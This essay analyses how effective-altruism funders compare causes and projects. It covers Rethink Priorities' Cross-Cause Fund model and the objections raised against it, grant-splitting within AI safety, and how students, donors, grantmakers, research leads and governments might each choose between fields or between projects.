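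At launch, the model cut the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%. When a commenter suggested that this was too little, Rethink Priorities answered that a 90% cut would barely increase the share for AI, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks because biosecurity and nuclear work would also lose value. These scores help explain why AI would gain so little. In the neutral example, a 90% cut would leave biosecurity at 1.12 × 10<sup>30</sup>, still just above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Where the AI fund's score is negative, discounting other funds cannot make it positive.

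Other inputs affect the budget more. Small changes in the share of total extinction risk that comes from AI, pandemics or nuclear war can shift significant parts of it, and so can small changes in the moral weight of invertebrates. Rethink Priorities warns on the *Cross-Cause Fund* homepage that the split among the three catastrophic-risk funds is less certain than the rest. The model is therefore least reliable for deciding between AI safety and biosecurity. A detailed sensitivity analysis is still in preparation.

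### Objections to the fund

One commenter worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that its members' preferences could affect hundreds of subjective choices. Davis replied that the project's leader had started out in global health, and that people from all three causes had accused the team of favouring the others. He asked critics to name the assumptions they thought were wrong. The commenter answered that a team's make-up still matters when so many choices are subjective. Both points are reasonable, and the most useful response would be for a second group to build its own model, which Davis said he would welcome.

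Another commenter argued that campaigns to free hens from cages change how much farmland is needed for feed, and so affect enormous numbers of ants and termites. Rethink Priorities answered that it had no consistent way to model such side effects for every intervention. The commenter pointed out that the model does include effects more than 500 years from now, which are also extremely uncertain. The researchers replied that they could use existing methods to model extinction risk, and that people broadly agree that preventing extinction is good, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. They added that five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, give no weight to effects after the first 100 years.

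Davis based the 40% discount on his own judgement and informal conversations with several people who work on AI or on setting priorities. He called it an approximation and thought biosecurity and nuclear work might deserve different figures. The model now has a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI makes the fund's work more valuable.

Another problem is estimating marginal cost-effectiveness, which the fund exists to compare. In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' *cross cause fund our first distribution round*, a commenter noticed that the estimate for cage-free campaigns relied on the average results of past spending. A researcher replied that the team had cut the figure from one of its two sources by 70% to allow for diminishing returns, and called this a rough guess. Comparing funds spares Rethink Priorities from reviewing each project, but somebody still has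 to estimate what additional money would achieve.

The split also assumes a budget of $200 million, but the first round distributed a little over $700,000. Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of what one very large donor would give. That works if other donors supply the rest in roughly the right proportions. If they don't, the first $700,000 might do more good in fewer funds, as the examples with smaller budgets suggest.

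Spending a million dollars on research to guide a $200 million budget is justified if it improves the results by at least 0.5%, which is a low bar. Rethink Priorities defends the cost of modelling with a much smaller figure, saying that even a 0.001% improvement could justify that spending when donors allocate hundreds of millions of dollars. This arithmetic is wrong, since 0.001% of $200 million is only $2,000. For a $700,000 round, a million-dollar model would have to more than double the good done to justify its cost.

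Rethink Priorities criticises choosing causes first, but its fund also searches in stages. It wanted at least one fund from each major cause, and considered only funds with usable data that it felt able to vet. Climate change and the protection of democracy are still missing from the comparison. The organisation says a fund's absence is not a judgement on its quality, so, as in any staged search, the best option may have been left out.

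### A large funder's choice within AI safety

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, has to choose between areas within AI as well as between causes. In its November newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) mentioned posts by its leaders about such choices, explaining why it funds work both to harness AI's benefits and to reduce its risks, and why AI safety and security need more philanthropy. Its two-stage process for launching new funds, described earlier, is also a form of staged search.

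Dickens also found that it was one of the funders inviting proposals for technical safety research. A call for proposals combines the two levels. The funder chooses the topics and researchers supply the projects, so the funder doesn't have to think of every project. A researcher whose idea fits none of the topics may not apply. Reserving part of the budget for unlisted ideas would serve the same purpose as sampling projects from rejected areas.

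Once the proposals are in, a funder can use them to correct how it divides money between areas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weakest technical grant it funds lowers the probability of catastrophe by 3 in a million per $1 million, and the best governance grant it rejects would lower it by 8 in a million per $1 million. Moving $5 million from technical grants like the first to governance grants like the second would lower the probability by a further 25 in a million.

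The funder should be cautious about relying on one pair of grants. If each estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, there is roughly a 26% chance that the technical grant is better. If the funder compares five grants near the cut-off in each area, finds the same typical gap, and the errors are independent, the chance of moving money the wrong way falls to about 8%. The comparison takes ten estimates of grants the funder has already reviewed, and it doesn't need a separate score for each area.

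### Which level suits which decision

A student choosing a field can't yet see its projects, so she should mostly compare areas and give timing a lot of weight. If Dickens's range of 25–75% for transformative AI within five years is right, and work done after it arrives is worth nothing, a five-year PhD has to lead to work 1.3 to 4 times as valuable as what she could do afterwards without it. Skills that are useful in several areas, such as machine learning, will stay useful if the ranking of areas changes. She would also learn more about whether she is good at the work from a short project in a field than from any comparison of areas.

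A $2,000 donation is too small to justify weeks of research, so the donor should choose an area and let a fund manager choose the projects. She still needs to check that the fund fits her views and will keep making grants. For example, Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that two of the funds it supports plan their final grant rounds for late 2026. Giving What We Can also does not expect to put the Risks and Resilience Fund's whole fourth-quarter balance into a fund for nuclear weapons policy, because donors disagree about which risks matter. A small donor should choose a project herself mainly when she knows something that fund managers don't, such as how good a former colleague's team is.

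A grantmaker's main task is to compare projects, because each decision is about a particular team and budget. She already has the expertise to judge proposals in her own area, and reviewing them is worth the effort when she allocates millions of dollars. A few times a year, she could exchange borderline proposals with grantmakers in other areas to check whether money should move from one area to another.

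For the leader of a research team, the useful comparison is usually between projects the team could start now. These projects share many inputs, so the leader can concentrate on each one's chance of success, how long it would take and whether anyone would use the result. If the team changes areas and retraining takes six months of a two-year grant, it loses a quarter of its working time, and the new project has to be at least a third more valuable per month to make up for it.

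A government setting a budget has to start with areas, because ministers can't review hundreds of proposals and the sums are large enough to change how crowded a field is. Ministers could ask each agency what another $50 million would buy, with several example projects and their expected results. If an important area has too few projects, the government can create them by funding new laboratories or training programmes. It should also consider options that barely appear in a budget, which a comparison of spending programmes alone would miss. For example, requiring AI companies to use a proven monitor might cost the state very little.
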